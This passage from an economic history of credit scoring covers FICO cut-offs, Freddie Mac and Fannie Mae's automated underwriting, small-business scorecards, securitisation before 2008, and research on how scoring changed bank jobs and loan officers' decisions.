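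Other firms ignored the underwriters and estimated the weights from borrowers' repayment records, as Durand had with instalment loans. Many lenders doubted that a credit score could help with mortgages. Academic theory at the time held that borrowers default when they owe sufficiently more than the house is worth, whatever their character or circumstances. In practice people default when they lose a job or fall ill and cannot sell the house for enough to repay the loan. Freddie Mac's data showed that borrowers with FICO scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660.

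The debt-to-income ratio, which underwriters had relied on heavily, turned out to predict default only weakly. A borrower who loses a job cannot pay, whether the mortgage took 25% or 45% of the lost salary. As with Durand's puzzle about income, part of the explanation may be that underwriters had already refused most people with high ratios.

### Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae

Freddie Mac and its rival Fannie Mae are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, so most American lenders followed their guidelines. In July 1995, Freddie Mac wrote to its lenders recommending that they use FICO scores to decide how closely to examine an application. Applications with scores above 660 needed only a basic review. Between 620 and 660, an underwriter should review the whole file. Below 620, the lender should be cautious and, unless there were extenuating circumstances, treat the score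 as a strong sign that the borrower was not willing enough to repay. Fannie Mae recommended the same cut-offs within months.

Freddie Mac also issued a one-page worksheet for one of its affordable-housing programmes. The underwriter added up "risk units", and a loan with 15 or fewer met the standard. Foote and colleagues work through three invented loans:

| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
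| Loan as a share of the house's value | 90% (0) | 90% (0) | 99.5% (+13) |
| FICO score | over 790 (−16) | 640 (+17) | over 790 (−16) |
| Debt payments as a share of income | over 50.5% (+30) | below 32.6% (0) | 50.5% (+18) |
| Savings, in months of payments | 2–3 (0) | 2–3 (0) | 5 (−6) |
| Interest rate | fixed (0) | fixed (0) | adjustable (+6) |
| Total risk units | 14, passes | 17, fails | 15, passes |

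Under the old limits, loan B would have looked the safest of the three, and loans A and C would probably have failed on income alone.

In 1995, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both released automated underwriting software, which makes or recommends a loan decision using a score and a set of rules. A lender entered the details of an application, and Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector returned "accept", meaning that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis, or "caution", which sent the application to a human underwriter. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter at first mostly automated the existing manual guidelines, then moved to statistical rules like Freddie Mac's in about 1997.

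Lenders took several years to adopt the software. Each company refused to accept the other's automated decisions, and in late 1995 a Loan Prospector approval cost about $400. One lender said in 1996 that the system did not seem to save any money after fees. Less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either system in the first half of 1997. Another refinancing boom in 1998 changed lenders' minds, and by 2002 automated systems of all kinds handled about two-thirds of American home mortgages, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006). A Fannie Mae study, reported in Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002), estimated that lenders saved about $1,300 per loan if they used the software when they took the application. Fannie Mae was selling the software, so the estimate may be high.

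### Testing the software against underwriters

Freddie Mac had an unusual opportunity to test its software. It had bought nearly 1,000 loans from a major lender through an affordable-housing programme, and its quality-control staff suspected that many fell outside its guidelines. Staff scored a sample of 700 on the worksheet in a few hours and found about half good enough to buy. Human underwriters then took six months to review all the loans and also passed about half, though often not the same ones. Because Freddie Mac already owned the loans, it could see what happened to those each method would have refused, which was not possible in the trials of the 1960s.

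Over the first three years, loans that had failed on the worksheet went into foreclosure almost three times as often as those that had passed, and fell 30 days behind nine times as often. Loans that the underwriters had failed did about as well as those they had passed, and one account of the test concluded that the underwriters had done little or no better than chance.

Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002) then ran two versions of Loan Prospector on the same loans. In the table below, delinquency means falling at least 90 days behind, and a rate of 1.00 is the average for the whole sample.

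| Who rated the loans | Share rated acceptable | Delinquency, acceptable loans | Delinquency, other loans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 44.8% | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | 87.4% | 0.70 | 3.1 |

The 1995 version of the software and the underwriters reached different decisions on nearly half the loans. Loans that only the software approved had a delinquency rate of 0.21, compared with 1.75 for those that only the underwriters approved. Freddie Mac used much of the gain in accuracy to approve more people. The 2000 version approved seven loans in eight, and as a group these still performed better than the half that the underwriters had approved.

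This is much stronger evidence than anything from the scorecard's early decades, but it has limits. The loans came from a single lender, which had already approved all of them. Freddie Mac's own staff ran the test, and the 2000 version probably benefited from what the company had learned about loans of the same period. The underwriters also worked from files, with no chance to talk to the borrowers. The test therefore shows that software weighed recorded facts better than people did, but it doesn't measure what a loan officer might have learned in an interview.

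### Larger mortgages

One early beneficiary of automated underwriting was Louise Beyler of Gainesville, Georgia, who was self-employed and earned $19,000 a year. She wanted to buy a $105,500 house, and the payments would take nearly 45% of her income. She got approval in three days.

*Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) separates the effect of the new rules from that of automation. It compares the first lenders to use Loan Prospector with the first to use Desktop Underwriter, which initially applied the old rules. Both groups automated at the same time, and lenders mostly chose the system owned by the company that already bought their loans. Among borrowers of similar income in the same postal area, Loan Prospector raised the share of loans above two and a half times income by about two percentage points, from 22%. The increase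 was similar for rich and poor borrowers.

Automated underwriting saved a modest amount of time. Loan Prospector users closed loans about four days faster and refused them 11 days faster than similar lenders that had neither system. An underwriting decision takes up only a small part of the weeks needed to complete a house purchase, so automating it mainly changed who could borrow and how much.

### Small businesses and their owners

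Bankers had thought that scoring would not work for business loans. They believed that a lender had to understand how a firm made money to judge whether it could repay, and that firms differed too much to be rated with a table of points. A banker in the 1990s would ask for tax returns, financial statements and a business plan, and consider the owner's character.

Fair, Isaac pooled data from 17 banks and found that, for small loans, the owner's personal credit history predicted repayment better than the firm's accounts did. The owner of a very small firm makes the decisions and often supplies the money, so an owner who pays personal debts on time will probably see that the firm pays too. The smallest firms also tend to have the least informative accounts. Analysts could therefore reuse the bureau data they already had for consumers and add a few facts about the firm's industry and payment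 record. Fair, Isaac's most popular small-business scorecard used no financial statements.

It launched the system in 1995. Review time fell from an average of 12 hours to as little as 25 minutes, according to American Banker's *Would Credit Scoring Backfire in a Recession?*. The time a bank saved depended on how many applications its lenders still reviewed. Chase approved the top-scoring 10% automatically, rejected the bottom 10%, and had lenders review the other 80%. If a reviewed application still took 12 hours and an automatic one took 25 minutes, 100 applications would need 968 hours instead of 1,200, a saving of 19%. Fair, Isaac advised banks to review no more than 20%, which would reduce the total to about 273 hours.

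Scoring saved time partly because the software compared an applicant's figures with those of similar firms without verifying them. "The only assurance we have is that the business owner is being honest," Asch said. A detailed check would have cancelled out the time saved.

In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of large banks, 56 of 95 had adopted small-business scoring by June 1997. Padhi, Woosley and Srinivasan report in *Credit Scoring and Small Business Lending in Low- and Moderate-Income Communities* that 62.6% of 99 respondents had done so by January 1998. Every bank that used scoring applied it to loans under $100,000, but only about a fifth applied it to loans above $250,000. Nearly all the scoring banks used the score as part of the decision, and 42% let it approve or reject some loans automatically, mostly those under $50,000. Banks thus began automating business lending with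 the smallest and most uniform loans, as one would expect from consumer lending.

### Amount, price and distance

Scoring seems to have increased small-business lending. *Small Business Loans, Small Banks and a Big Change in Technology* (Feldman, 1997) notes that business loans under $100,000 at the largest banks grew by 16% in the year to June 1996, compared with 4% the year before, when few banks were scoring. Frame, Srinivasan and Woosley (2001), using the Atlanta survey, associated scoring with an 8.4% increase in the share of small-business loans in a bank's portfolio, or about $4 billion per bank. Banks that chose to score may have been planning to expand anyway, so scoring may not explain all of the growth.

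Poorer areas did not lose out on small-business loans, though some critics had feared they would. Padhi and colleagues compared banks across six southern states in 1997 and found that banks using credit scoring lent more to small businesses in low-income areas than other banks did, after allowing for whether they had branches nearby. The results for moderate-income areas were mixed.

With scoring, interest rates on small-business loans varied more widely. A loan officer's customers had tended to pay similar rates, but Wells Fargo charged small firms from one to eight percentage points above the prime rate, or 9.5% to 16.5% in September 1997. Safer firms could borrow at lower rates, while some riskier firms paid high rates for loans they would not have got before. Berger, Frame and Miller (2005) found the same pattern across large banks, where scoring was associated with more lending under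 $100,000, at higher average rates and higher average risk.

Distance mattered less because lenders no longer needed to meet borrowers. By mid-1996, Wells Fargo had made more than 200,000 preapproved small-business loans worth $4 billion, or about $20,000 each. In one survey, a quarter of banks had mailed preapproved applications to small firms in 1996, up from almost none in 1992. Feldman quoted a Pittsburgh banker on competing with local lenders: "When we go to Kansas, we will have the lowest costs". Small banks had held their share of this market largely because they knew the local firms. Feldman expected them to keep the customers who wanted personal contact or unusual terms, and to earn less on the rest.

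### What the score left out before 2008

Scoring also made loans easier to sell. In securitisation, a lender pools many loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. Investors cannot interview thousands of borrowers, so they want loans described by a few standard numbers. Bhidé (2017) argues that limiting what lenders take into account helps make large-scale securitisation possible, because buyers worry less that the seller knows something they do not.

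A lender that expects to sell a loan has less reason to learn anything about the borrower beyond the credit score. Keys and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, using subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with weak credit. They focused on loans with little documentation, where the lender's own enquiries would have mattered most. Investors bought these loans more readily when the borrower's FICO score was above 620. Borrowers just above 620 should have been slightly safer than those just below it, but they defaulted about 10% to 25% more often. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had screened less carefully when they expected to sell.

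Bubb and Kaufman (2014) disagreed about the cause. In its 1995 letter, Freddie Mac had told lenders to take more care with borrowers scoring below 620, so lenders may have screened those borrowers harder whether or not they meant to sell the loans. In that case, the jump in defaults at 620 shows that careful human review still caught something the score missed, but does not show that securitisation discouraged that review.

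Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied how securitisation affected default models, using subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006. As securitisation grew, lenders setting interest rates relied increasingly on the information they reported to investors and ignored the rest. A model fitted to the early loans then underestimated defaults on the later ones, especially among borrowers about whom soft information would have been most useful.

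Suppose two kinds of borrowers have a score of 680. Those with secure jobs default 5% of the time, and those whose jobs are about to end default 15% of the time. A lender that keeps its loans asks about applicants' jobs and refuses the second kind, so its records show a 5% default rate at 680. A statistician builds a model on those records. The lender then starts selling its loans, stops asking, and accepts both kinds in equal numbers. The default rate at 680 doubles to 10%, although every score is correct and the model has not changed. The model's prediction had depended on the loan officer's enquiries, which were not in the data.

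### Falling house prices

Falling house prices could also explain much of the loss. A borrower who owes $180,000 on a $200,000 house and loses a job can sell and repay the loan if the price has risen by 10%. If the price has fallen by 20%, the sale brings in $160,000, and default is much more likely. Lenders could have screened as carefully as before and still suffered far heavier losses once prices fell. Models fitted to years of rising prices would have underestimated defaults for the same reason.

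Foote and colleagues also doubt that looser lending rules caused the boom. Automated underwriting had loosened the limits on income in the 1990s, before the boom. In the 2000s, the average new mortgage grew at a similar rate for borrowers at every income level, which fits a widespread belief that prices would keep rising. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that lenders adopted the software gradually and that it loosened limits across all incomes, so looser rules could have produced the same pattern. They estimate that the spread of automated underwriting could account for a 16% rise in house prices between 1993 and 2005. They extrapolated from a few early lenders to the whole country, so this estimate is much less secure than their findings on loan size.

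Falling house prices probably explain most of the losses. If 10% of comparable loans would have defaulted anyway, the gap that Keys and colleagues found would raise the figure to between 11% and 12.5%, a real increase but not enough to cause a financial crisis. But falling prices cannot explain the gap, because borrowers on either side of a score of 620 faced the same housing market.

Bankers had worried about a downturn from the beginning. When American Banker asked Asch how small-business scorecards would cope with one, he answered that firms would start paying their suppliers late, their scores would drop, and banks would approve fewer of them. That protects a bank against new applicants in a recession, but it does not protect it from losses on loans already on its books, or from borrowers whose scores were fine until they could no longer sell their houses.

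## What happened to bank jobs, 1980 to 2026

Credit scoring cut the time needed to review a small-business loan from hours to minutes. That alone does not show that bankers' jobs lost skill, because a bank could have had its lenders spend the saved time on harder cases. Changes such as shorter training, less discretion and lower relative pay would be better evidence of deskilling. The best evidence on training and discretion is British, and the best on pay is American.

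### The branch manager's trade

*The computer says no*, an oral history of British banking, draws on interviews with 32 retired bankers. Most had joined a bank in the 1950s or 1960s at 16 or 17, straight after their school exams. They started as junior clerks (one remembered sticking stamps on envelopes) and worked their way up through cashier, securities clerk and senior clerk, with spells at regional offices that supervised lending. Nobody rose above senior clerk without passing the Institute of Bankers' exams, which covered valuing assets, budgeting and cash-flow projections. The bankers learned the rest on the job, partly under an older manager. They thought a graduate training programme could not replace this experience, because a manager needed to have done every job in the branch.

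A branch manager's job centred on lending to local businesses, which brought in most of the branch's income and was the main route to promotion. Each manager had a personal lending limit, which the interviewees saw as a measure of the bank's trust. In the early 2000s, one HSBC manager could lend up to £100,000 without asking anybody, while the nearest manager at a rival bank could lend £30,000, and only if the loan passed credit scoring. A manager who lent badly could lose all authority to lend. Midland Bank, which later became part of HSBC, announced such cases in a daily circular as transfers to duties where "his signature is no longer required", which usually meant a back-office job.

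Within the limit, managers had a lot of freedom. One Barclays manager who took over a market-town branch in the early 1980s was told to develop the business, and he decided for himself whether to do that through loans, deposits or insurance. Braverman measured skill by training time, and by that measure the job was highly skilled, although most managers had left school at 16.

### How managers lost their lending

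One former Midland manager dated the change to a reorganisation between 1980 and 1983. The bank moved business lending to an area office and left the branch manager with small personal loans and the daily running of the branch. "You deskilled his job," he told the interviewer. Another saw the reorganisation as a way to replace branch managers with clerks. Some displaced managers moved to specialist lending centres, and others retired early or lost their jobs. Before its merger with Lloyds in 1995, TSB grouped its branches into clusters of eight to ten under one senior manager and moved paperwork to processing centres, and 2,000 managers lost their posts.

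Banks introduced credit scoring gradually, first for personal loans and later for small businesses. At first managers could override the score, but the banks later made this harder. The Barclays manager remembered that soon after his bank began scoring personal loans, in about 1982, it reprimanded him for refusing customers with passing scores. He knew their history and thought they could not afford the repayments, but the bank told him this was not relevant. Because he had refused the loans, nobody could find out whether the customers would have repaid them.

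Scoring also meant that a branch was not blamed when a loan that had passed the score went bad. A subsidiary of the Bank of Scotland presented this to its staff as a major advantage when it introduced scoring in the 1980s. Some managers may have welcomed it, but managers who are not held responsible for a lending decision are usually no longer the ones making it.

Two of the signs of deskilling are clear, since managers lost discretion and the branch no longer needed someone with a manager's training. The replacement of expensive staff by cheaper ones is less clear-cut, because the clerks took over the manager's office but not the manager's work. Business lending went to specialists elsewhere, and part of it later went to scorecards. The branch job therefore required less skill, but this doesn't show whether lending as a whole did.

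### How far to trust the interviews

Most of the interviewees volunteered by answering notices in the retirement magazines of Barclays and HSBC, and five came through friends and acquaintances. Twenty-eight of the 32 had worked for those two banks (counting Midland as HSBC), and none came from NatWest, another of the four big British banks. People who answer such a notice probably care more about the old job than people who were glad to leave it. The banks' archives were little help in checking what the interviewees said, because they held few documents on how branches worked and the banks keep records closed for 30 years.

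Most managers accepted scoring for personal loans, and some said that it had predicted repayment better than they had and left them more time for other work. Most objected to scoring business loans, but they disagreed on whether a manager's judgement was more reliable there. The banks blamed the loan interview for many of the bad debts of the 1980s and 1990s.

The interviews are therefore good evidence that managers lost discretion, since the managers knew what the bank allowed them to do, but weak evidence that lending got worse. Discretion let managers consider a customer's character and circumstances and show compassion, but it also let them favour friends or turn people away out of prejudice, which retired managers are unlikely to dwell on.

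### Scoring among the other changes

British banks centralised lending, introduced sales targets and closed branches in the same decades they adopted credit scoring. All of these changed the manager's job, so scorecards were not the only cause.

Banks seem to have centralised lending before they adopted credit scoring, at least for business loans. According to research cited in *The computer says no*, a big British bank was still not scoring business loans in the late 1980s. If the Midland manager's dates are right, his bank took lending out of the branches several years before a scorecard could have made the decisions. He may have misremembered, however, and other accounts put Midland's large-scale downgrading of branches in the early 1990s, when the two changes would have overlapped more. Banks also moved at different speeds. Branch managers in Scotland still had a lot of autonomy over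 business loans in the early 1990s, and the HSBC manager had his £100,000 limit a decade later.

When a bank moves loans to an area office, only the branch loses skill, because an experienced lender still judges them. With credit scoring, nobody judges most loans. Scoring also made centralisation easier, because branches no longer needed people who could assess a borrower.

Until the 1980s, managers were only loosely accountable for their branch's profit and costs. In the 1990s the banks set many more targets, tied them to pay and checked them constantly. One manager's area director telephoned almost every day to ask what he was selling. Targets did not stop managers from refusing loans, but refusals made the targets harder to meet, and some interviewees thought this pressure had led to bad lending. Combined with credit scoring, targets left little room for caution, because managers were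 under pressure to lend and no longer had the authority to refuse loans that scoring had approved.

Branch closures eliminated managers' jobs regardless of how skilled the work was. British banks closed 22% of their branches between 1995 and 2003. In the United States, researchers at the Richmond Fed link closures to the spread of mobile banking, led by younger and better-educated households who visited branches less and moved their deposits for better rates. A fall in the number of managers is therefore weak evidence of deskilling, and even weaker evidence that credit scoring caused it.

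### Two American banks

American banks were reorganising at the same time, but not all in the same way. For *It's Not Just the ATMs* (2001), Hunter, Bernhardt and colleagues interviewed staff at two American banks between 1997 and 1999 and tracked the content and pay of selected jobs. Restructuring and new technology raised the earnings of college-educated workers. The two banks chose different strategies for jobs that needed less schooling, and tellers in particular fared differently as a result. Hunter and colleagues concluded that technology gives managers an opportunity to reform work but does not determine what happens to jobs or pay.

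One of those researchers also studied a large bank with hundreds of branches, given the false name National Bank. *Retail Banking*, by Frei, Marker and Hunter, describes how it set out to turn its branches into what it called financial stores. Administrative work had piled up in the branches over decades, and staff spent more time on it than on customers. The bank moved most of it to central offices. Customers who dialled their branch's old number now reached a call centre, and an employee steered those who walked in to a cash machine or a telephone unless they really needed a person. The staff who remained in the branches were supposed to sell. Consultants forecast that the branches would need 65% fewer tellers, which proved too optimistic.

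Scoring played little part in this redesign, yet the change in the branch jobs closely resembles the one the British managers described. Service staff gave up administration and routine account work, and the bank asked them to sell instead. It is hard to say whether selling takes more skill than administration, and the answer probably differs between employees.

According to *Where Do Women's Jobs Come From?*, a study of restructuring at a large American bank, managers designed the new jobs with assumptions about whether men or women would fill them. They presented the choices to staff based on the same assumptions, and employees mostly chose accordingly.

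### One technology on two floors

The clearest evidence that managers can choose how technology changes jobs comes from cheque processing rather than lending. For *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) spent 15 months interviewing and watching staff in two departments of one of the 20 largest American banks, which they call Cabot Bank. In 1994 the bank began photographing every cheque and using software to read the amounts. Both departments had the same technology and the same vice-president.

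Downstairs, staff processed ordinary deposits. Before 1994, a proof machine operator handled a bundle of cheques from start to finish. She took out the staples, keyed in and added up the amounts, and tracked down the error if the total did not match the deposit slip. Afterwards, software read the amount on 57% of the cheques, and the bank divided the rest of her work among three jobs.

| Job downstairs | Workers per million cheques | Hourly pay (1998 dollars) |
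| --- | --- | --- |
| 1988: proof machine operator | 67 | $10.03 |
| 1998: cheque preparer (staples, facing the same way) | 16 | $9.51 |
| 1998: keyer (amounts the software cannot read) | 15 | $10 plus bonus, up to $13.50 |
| 1998: image balancer (finding errors) | 22 | $11.00 |

This is Babbage's division of labour. Autor and colleagues suspect that the bank had not divided the operator's work earlier because passing paper cheques from one person to another took too long. Once staff could pass images instead, handing work over took almost no time, and dividing the job became worthwhile. The change partly deskilled the work, since nearly a third of the remaining workers did a job that most adults could do without training. But most of the former operators became image balancers, after 36 hours of classes and two weeks of help, and earned about 10% more than before.

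Upstairs, other staff dealt with the exceptions, about 3% of cheques, which had problems such as overdrafts, stopped payments or doubtful signatures. These jobs had been narrow from the start. One clerk checked signatures and another handled stop orders, so a customer's bad cheques could be split among three clerks. One manager said people "checked their brains at the door". The vice-president wanted better jobs as well as lower costs, so managers asked the clerks what annoyed them, then made each clerk responsible for every kind of exception on a set of customer accounts.

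After this reorganisation, the number of clerks needed to handle a day's 65,000 exceptions fell from 650 to 530, before the new technology was running. Cheque images then reduced the number to 470. Average pay rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour in 1998 dollars, though the first figure seems to leave out the better-paid fifth of the staff, so the true rise may have been smaller. The share of staff in posts that required independent work or initiative rose from 20% to 35%, and managers began to recruit college graduates for the first time. People with only a high-school education had held nearly all of the 180 jobs that disappeared, but the bank laid nobody off because so many clerks left each year.

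The technology removed the same kind of task on both floors, reading and moving paper, and managers decided how to combine the remaining tasks into jobs. This evidence comes from a single bank. Other banks that bought cheque imaging kept their exceptions jobs narrow, though Autor and colleagues say competition may eventually push all banks to the same design.

British banks faced a similar decision after they adopted scoring. Some of the retired managers said that scoring personal loans had given them more time for business customers, which would have broadened their jobs much as jobs broadened upstairs at Cabot. Most of the banks eventually removed the managers instead.

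### Employment and pay in American lending

The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys American employers every year about how many people they employ in each occupation. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* lists 79,400 credit authorisers, checkers and clerks, who looked into applicants' credit histories, sometimes interviewed applicants, and processed applications. Later editions list 67,480 for May 2007, 51,240 for May 2011 and 14,290 for May 2023. Credit analysts, who study financial statements and report on how risky a loan would be, numbered 68,910 in May 2003, 61,500 in May 2005, 59,140 in May 2011 and 64,390 in May 2025, the latest year published (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

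| Occupation | Year | Jobs | Mean annual pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit authorisers, checkers and clerks | 2002 | 79,400 | $28,950 |
| | 2011 | 51,240 | $35,790 |
| | 2023 | 14,290 | $50,380 |
| Credit analysts | 2003 | 68,910 | $52,530 |
| | 2011 | 59,140 | $69,640 |
| | 2025 | 64,390 | $100,850 |
| Loan officers | 2023 | 321,090 | $84,490 |
| | 2025 | 274,330 | $87,790 |
| Loan interviewers and clerks (lending firms only) | 2025 | 132,850 | $52,280 |

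Credit authorisers were clerks who could process an application without an expert's training. Once software could look up the record and apply the score by itself, lenders needed few of them, and more than four in five of their jobs disappeared in 21 years. The pay of those who remained rose by 74%, about as much as consumer prices. Wagedex, a site that republishes the Bureau's figures, puts their median pay at $50,080 in May 2025, up 24.9% since 2019, compared with 24.5% for the typical occupation.

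This series is consistent with automation, but it does not show that the surviving job lost skill. Steady average pay does not show that the job kept its skill either, because the average depends on which jobs survive. Suppose 80 clerks do routine checks at $12 an hour and 20 handle difficult cases at $20, for an average of $13.60. If software takes over the routine checks and the 80 leave, the average rises to $20, although the remaining clerks' pay and work have not changed.

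Credit analysts fit upgrading best, though only mildly. Over 22 years, their numbers hardly changed and their pay rose by 92%, while prices rose by about 75%. They mostly work on loans that are too large or too unusual for a scorecard, so scoring may have left their expert tasks unchanged while software sped up the rest. But they earned just under twice as much as credit authorisers in both 2011 and 2025, so their pay grew at about the same rate as that of these clerks over that period.

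Employment figures for loan officers, the occupation that matters most, cannot show whether credit scoring deskilled the job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts mortgage agents, loan underwriters, collection analysts and payday lenders in the same category, so the count would not change if a bank replaced ten underwriters with ten salespeople. The 15% fall in the number of loan officers between 2023 and 2025 probably has more to do with mortgage lending, which boomed in 2020 and 2021 and then shrank as interest rates rose, than with any change in skill. Their pay is still high, with a median of $76,690 in May 2025, about 50% more than the $50,980 for all workers, according to the Bureau's *Loan Officers*. That premium is evidence against the view that scoring turned the job into clerical work.

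It is unclear how the number of loan clerks has changed, because there is no comparable past figure. In lending firms, their median pay is $49,860, compared with $76,070 for loan officers, and there are about six clerks for every ten officers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Credit Intermediation and Related Activities*. Data USA's *Loan interviewers & clerks* uses other survey data, which put the number of clerks at 119,318 in 2014 and 130,923 in 2024. The margin of error on the second figure alone is about 9,000, so the increase may be due to sampling error.

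Pay in one newer job has fallen in a way that looks like deskilling, at least for bankers. Since the early 2010s, banks have advertised for "universal bankers" and "relationship bankers", who serve customers, know something about loans and sell the bank's products. Kiernan, in *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, written for the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, reports that these jobs paid nearly $70,000 a year when they first appeared and pay about $52,000 now. Perhaps the job became easier to fill. Banks may also have stretched the title to cover people who would once have been tellers. In that case, the job has become worse for bankers but is still an improvement for those who would have been tellers, whose median pay is about $43,000.

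### Where the skill went

Some of the judgement that left the branches went to the statisticians who built the scorecards and the risk managers who set the cut-offs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 63,850 financial risk specialists in May 2025, almost exactly as many as credit analysts, with a mean wage of $124,420 a year. These specialists deal with all kinds of financial risk, not only lending, so the count gives only a rough idea of scale. Banks also hired other technical staff. *Technology in the Banking Sector and the Importance of Modern Skills* (Benmelech, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) found that banks' investment in technology rose sharply during the 2010s.

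These jobs need more formal training than the branch manager's, but far fewer people hold them. Suppose a bank has 300 branch managers who each spend a third of their time on lending, equivalent to 100 full-time lenders. The bank then scores the small loans, opens a centre with 25 specialists for the large ones, and employs five analysts to maintain the scorecards. Thirty people now do the expert work of 100. Each may know more about credit than any manager did, so the average hour spent judging loans has become more skilled, while 300 branch jobs have become less so. The retired managers and a bank executive who talked of higher skill could therefore both be right.

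Selling is harder to classify. The first duty the Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook lists for loan officers is contacting people or businesses to ask whether they need a loan. Most firms use underwriting software that recommends a decision. The officer reviews the recommendation and the applicant's finances, though for simple consumer loans the software may do all the underwriting. The officer also explains the options, collects the documents and guides the customer through the process, often for a commission. Loan officers at car dealers, where lending is part of selling the car, earn a median of $106,000, far more than those at lenders.

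The loan officer's job therefore seems to have exchanged one skill for another, at least in part. Employers pay well for people who can find borrowers and talk them through a mortgage, and software did not replace that ability. The British managers felt demoted because the bank no longer needed the skill they had spent years acquiring. But the American pay figures suggest that the job as a whole did not become easy enough for anyone to do.

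### The ladder from clerk to manager

The old British career in banking was a way up for people without much education. Many of the interviewees came from working-class families. One man's father delivered bread for a baker in all weathers and wanted his son to work indoors. But in the banks these men joined, only men had a realistic chance of rising above clerical work.

Centralisation left fewer junior jobs in the branches, because paperwork moved to processing centres, and fewer managers' posts to aim for, because lending moved to area offices. The banks also stopped wanting all-round bankers who had rotated through every department, and hired specialists instead.

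Kiernan reports that the number of bank tellers in the United States has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010 and that advertised vacancies have fallen by almost two-thirds. Of the tellers, 64% get a promotion within three years, but many of these are moves from teller to senior teller, and only 4% move into better-paid occupations such as loan officer. Most of the better-paid jobs usually require a degree, which 83% of tellers do not have. There is no comparable figure for the 1970s, so the 4% is not evidence that moving up used to be easier. Cabot Bank's upstairs department is one example of the change. It improved its clerks' jobs and at the same time began to fill them with graduates from outside.

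Entry requirements have risen for formal education and fallen for training on the job. American loan officers typically need a bachelor's degree, whereas the British managers had school exams at 16. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes the loan officers' training as some formal and informal instruction in the first few months, while the managers spent years in a series of jobs before they were allowed to lend. The difference is large, though the comparison mixes countries and kinds of lending. The degree requirement suggests upgrading, and the shorter training suggests that employers expect the software, or a specialist elsewhere, to supply what staff used to learn over years in the branch.

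The first lending centres could recruit their specialists from displaced branch managers, who had learned to judge borrowers on small loans before they were trusted with large ones. A bank that scores every small loan can no longer train lenders this way. It can have new lenders work beside experienced ones or assess old cases with known results, but it has to pay for that training separately, whereas branch staff used to learn through their ordinary work.

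## Tests of loan officers against scoring models, 2010 to 2026

A bank that scores every small loan loses whatever its lenders knew about borrowers beyond what is on the form. How much this matters depends on how good the lenders' judgement was. Freddie Mac's test in the 1990s could not measure this judgement, because the underwriters never spoke to the borrowers. Since 2010, economists have compared people and models in a wider range of lending, sometimes by assigning applications at random.

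### Why a large bank might waste what its officers know

In *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, Stein (2002) made the best-known theoretical case for the loan officer. He wanted to explain why large banks cut back on small-business lending after buying small banks, even though the loans they dropped seemed profitable on average.

Stein imagines a loan officer in Little Rock, Arkansas, who comes to believe that the president of a small company is honest, prudent and hardworking. This is soft information, because the officer cannot prove it to a superior in a report. If he runs the local bank, he can lend based on what he has learned, so he has a reason to learn it. If he works for a large bank, someone higher up may decide that prospects are better in Tulsa and cut the money for Little Rock. Because he knows his research could be wasted this way, he does less of it.

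Suppose two offices each have two possible borrowers and enough money for two loans. Each borrower is equally likely to be good or bad. A good borrower returns 10 on one loan and 16 on two, and a bad borrower returns 4 on one. An officer who knows nothing about the borrowers lends once to each and can expect 14. An officer who knows which borrowers are good gives both loans to the good one when there is only one, and can expect 15. Research in both offices therefore raises the expected total from 28 to 30. A head office with the same knowledge could also move money between offices, but this would raise the total only to 30.5. In this example, centralising gains at most 0.5 and could lose 2 if the officers stop researching their borrowers.

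With hard information, by contrast, officers can prove their case to head office and compete for its money, so they may do more research than they would in a small bank. Large banks should therefore do well in mortgages, and small banks in loans that depend on the borrower's character. Stein also expected officers in large banks to spend too much time writing reports, since head office rewards only what they can document.

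The theory assumes that loan officers with money to lend want to lend it to the best borrowers. Much of the evidence since 2010 concerns whether that assumption is true.

### Committees with and without a score

Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, ran an experiment at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that made loans averaging less than $1,300 to very small firms. The borrowers had no audited accounts, so loan officers collected the figures themselves. An officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch and multiplying by the average price of a meal. A committee of the officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then decided on the loan. If the committee could not decide, it sent the officer back for more information or referred the case to a regional manager, whose base pay was four to eight times an officer's.

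The bank had commissioned a credit score based on the information in its application files. Over four months in eight branches, the researchers randomly divided 1,421 applications into three groups. The committee never saw the score for the first group and saw it at the start for the second. For the third, it made a provisional decision, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards.

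Without a score, committees failed to decide 11% of applications. The score cut this by 4.6 percentage points, and referrals to regional managers fell by about half. Committees also spent 16% longer on each application, with most of the extra time going to the harder ones. In the group that made a provisional decision before seeing the score, about three-quarters of the improvement came at that stage, and committees almost never changed their decisions after seeing it. Members apparently already knew enough to decide but had been reluctant to. Perhaps they worked harder because the score might expose their mistakes, or perhaps they felt safer with a number to point to if the loan went bad.

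The experiment found no significant change in defaults. When Paravisini and Schoar compared the eight branches with similar ones elsewhere, defaults were 1.2 percentage points lower, from a base of 9.5%, a weakly significant difference. The experiment probably understates the effect, because committees seem to have learned to guess the score. By the third month they reached a decision as often without it as with it.

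Scoring took decisions away from British branch managers, but at BancaMia it moved them down to the branches. Cheaper staff settled cases that had gone to expensive managers, which is the saving Babbage described, and the committees gained discretion. The bank kept its officers because the score depended on their ratings of how well the borrower knew the business and how organised it seemed. Part of the officers' soft information had therefore gone into the model.

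### Knowing the borrower

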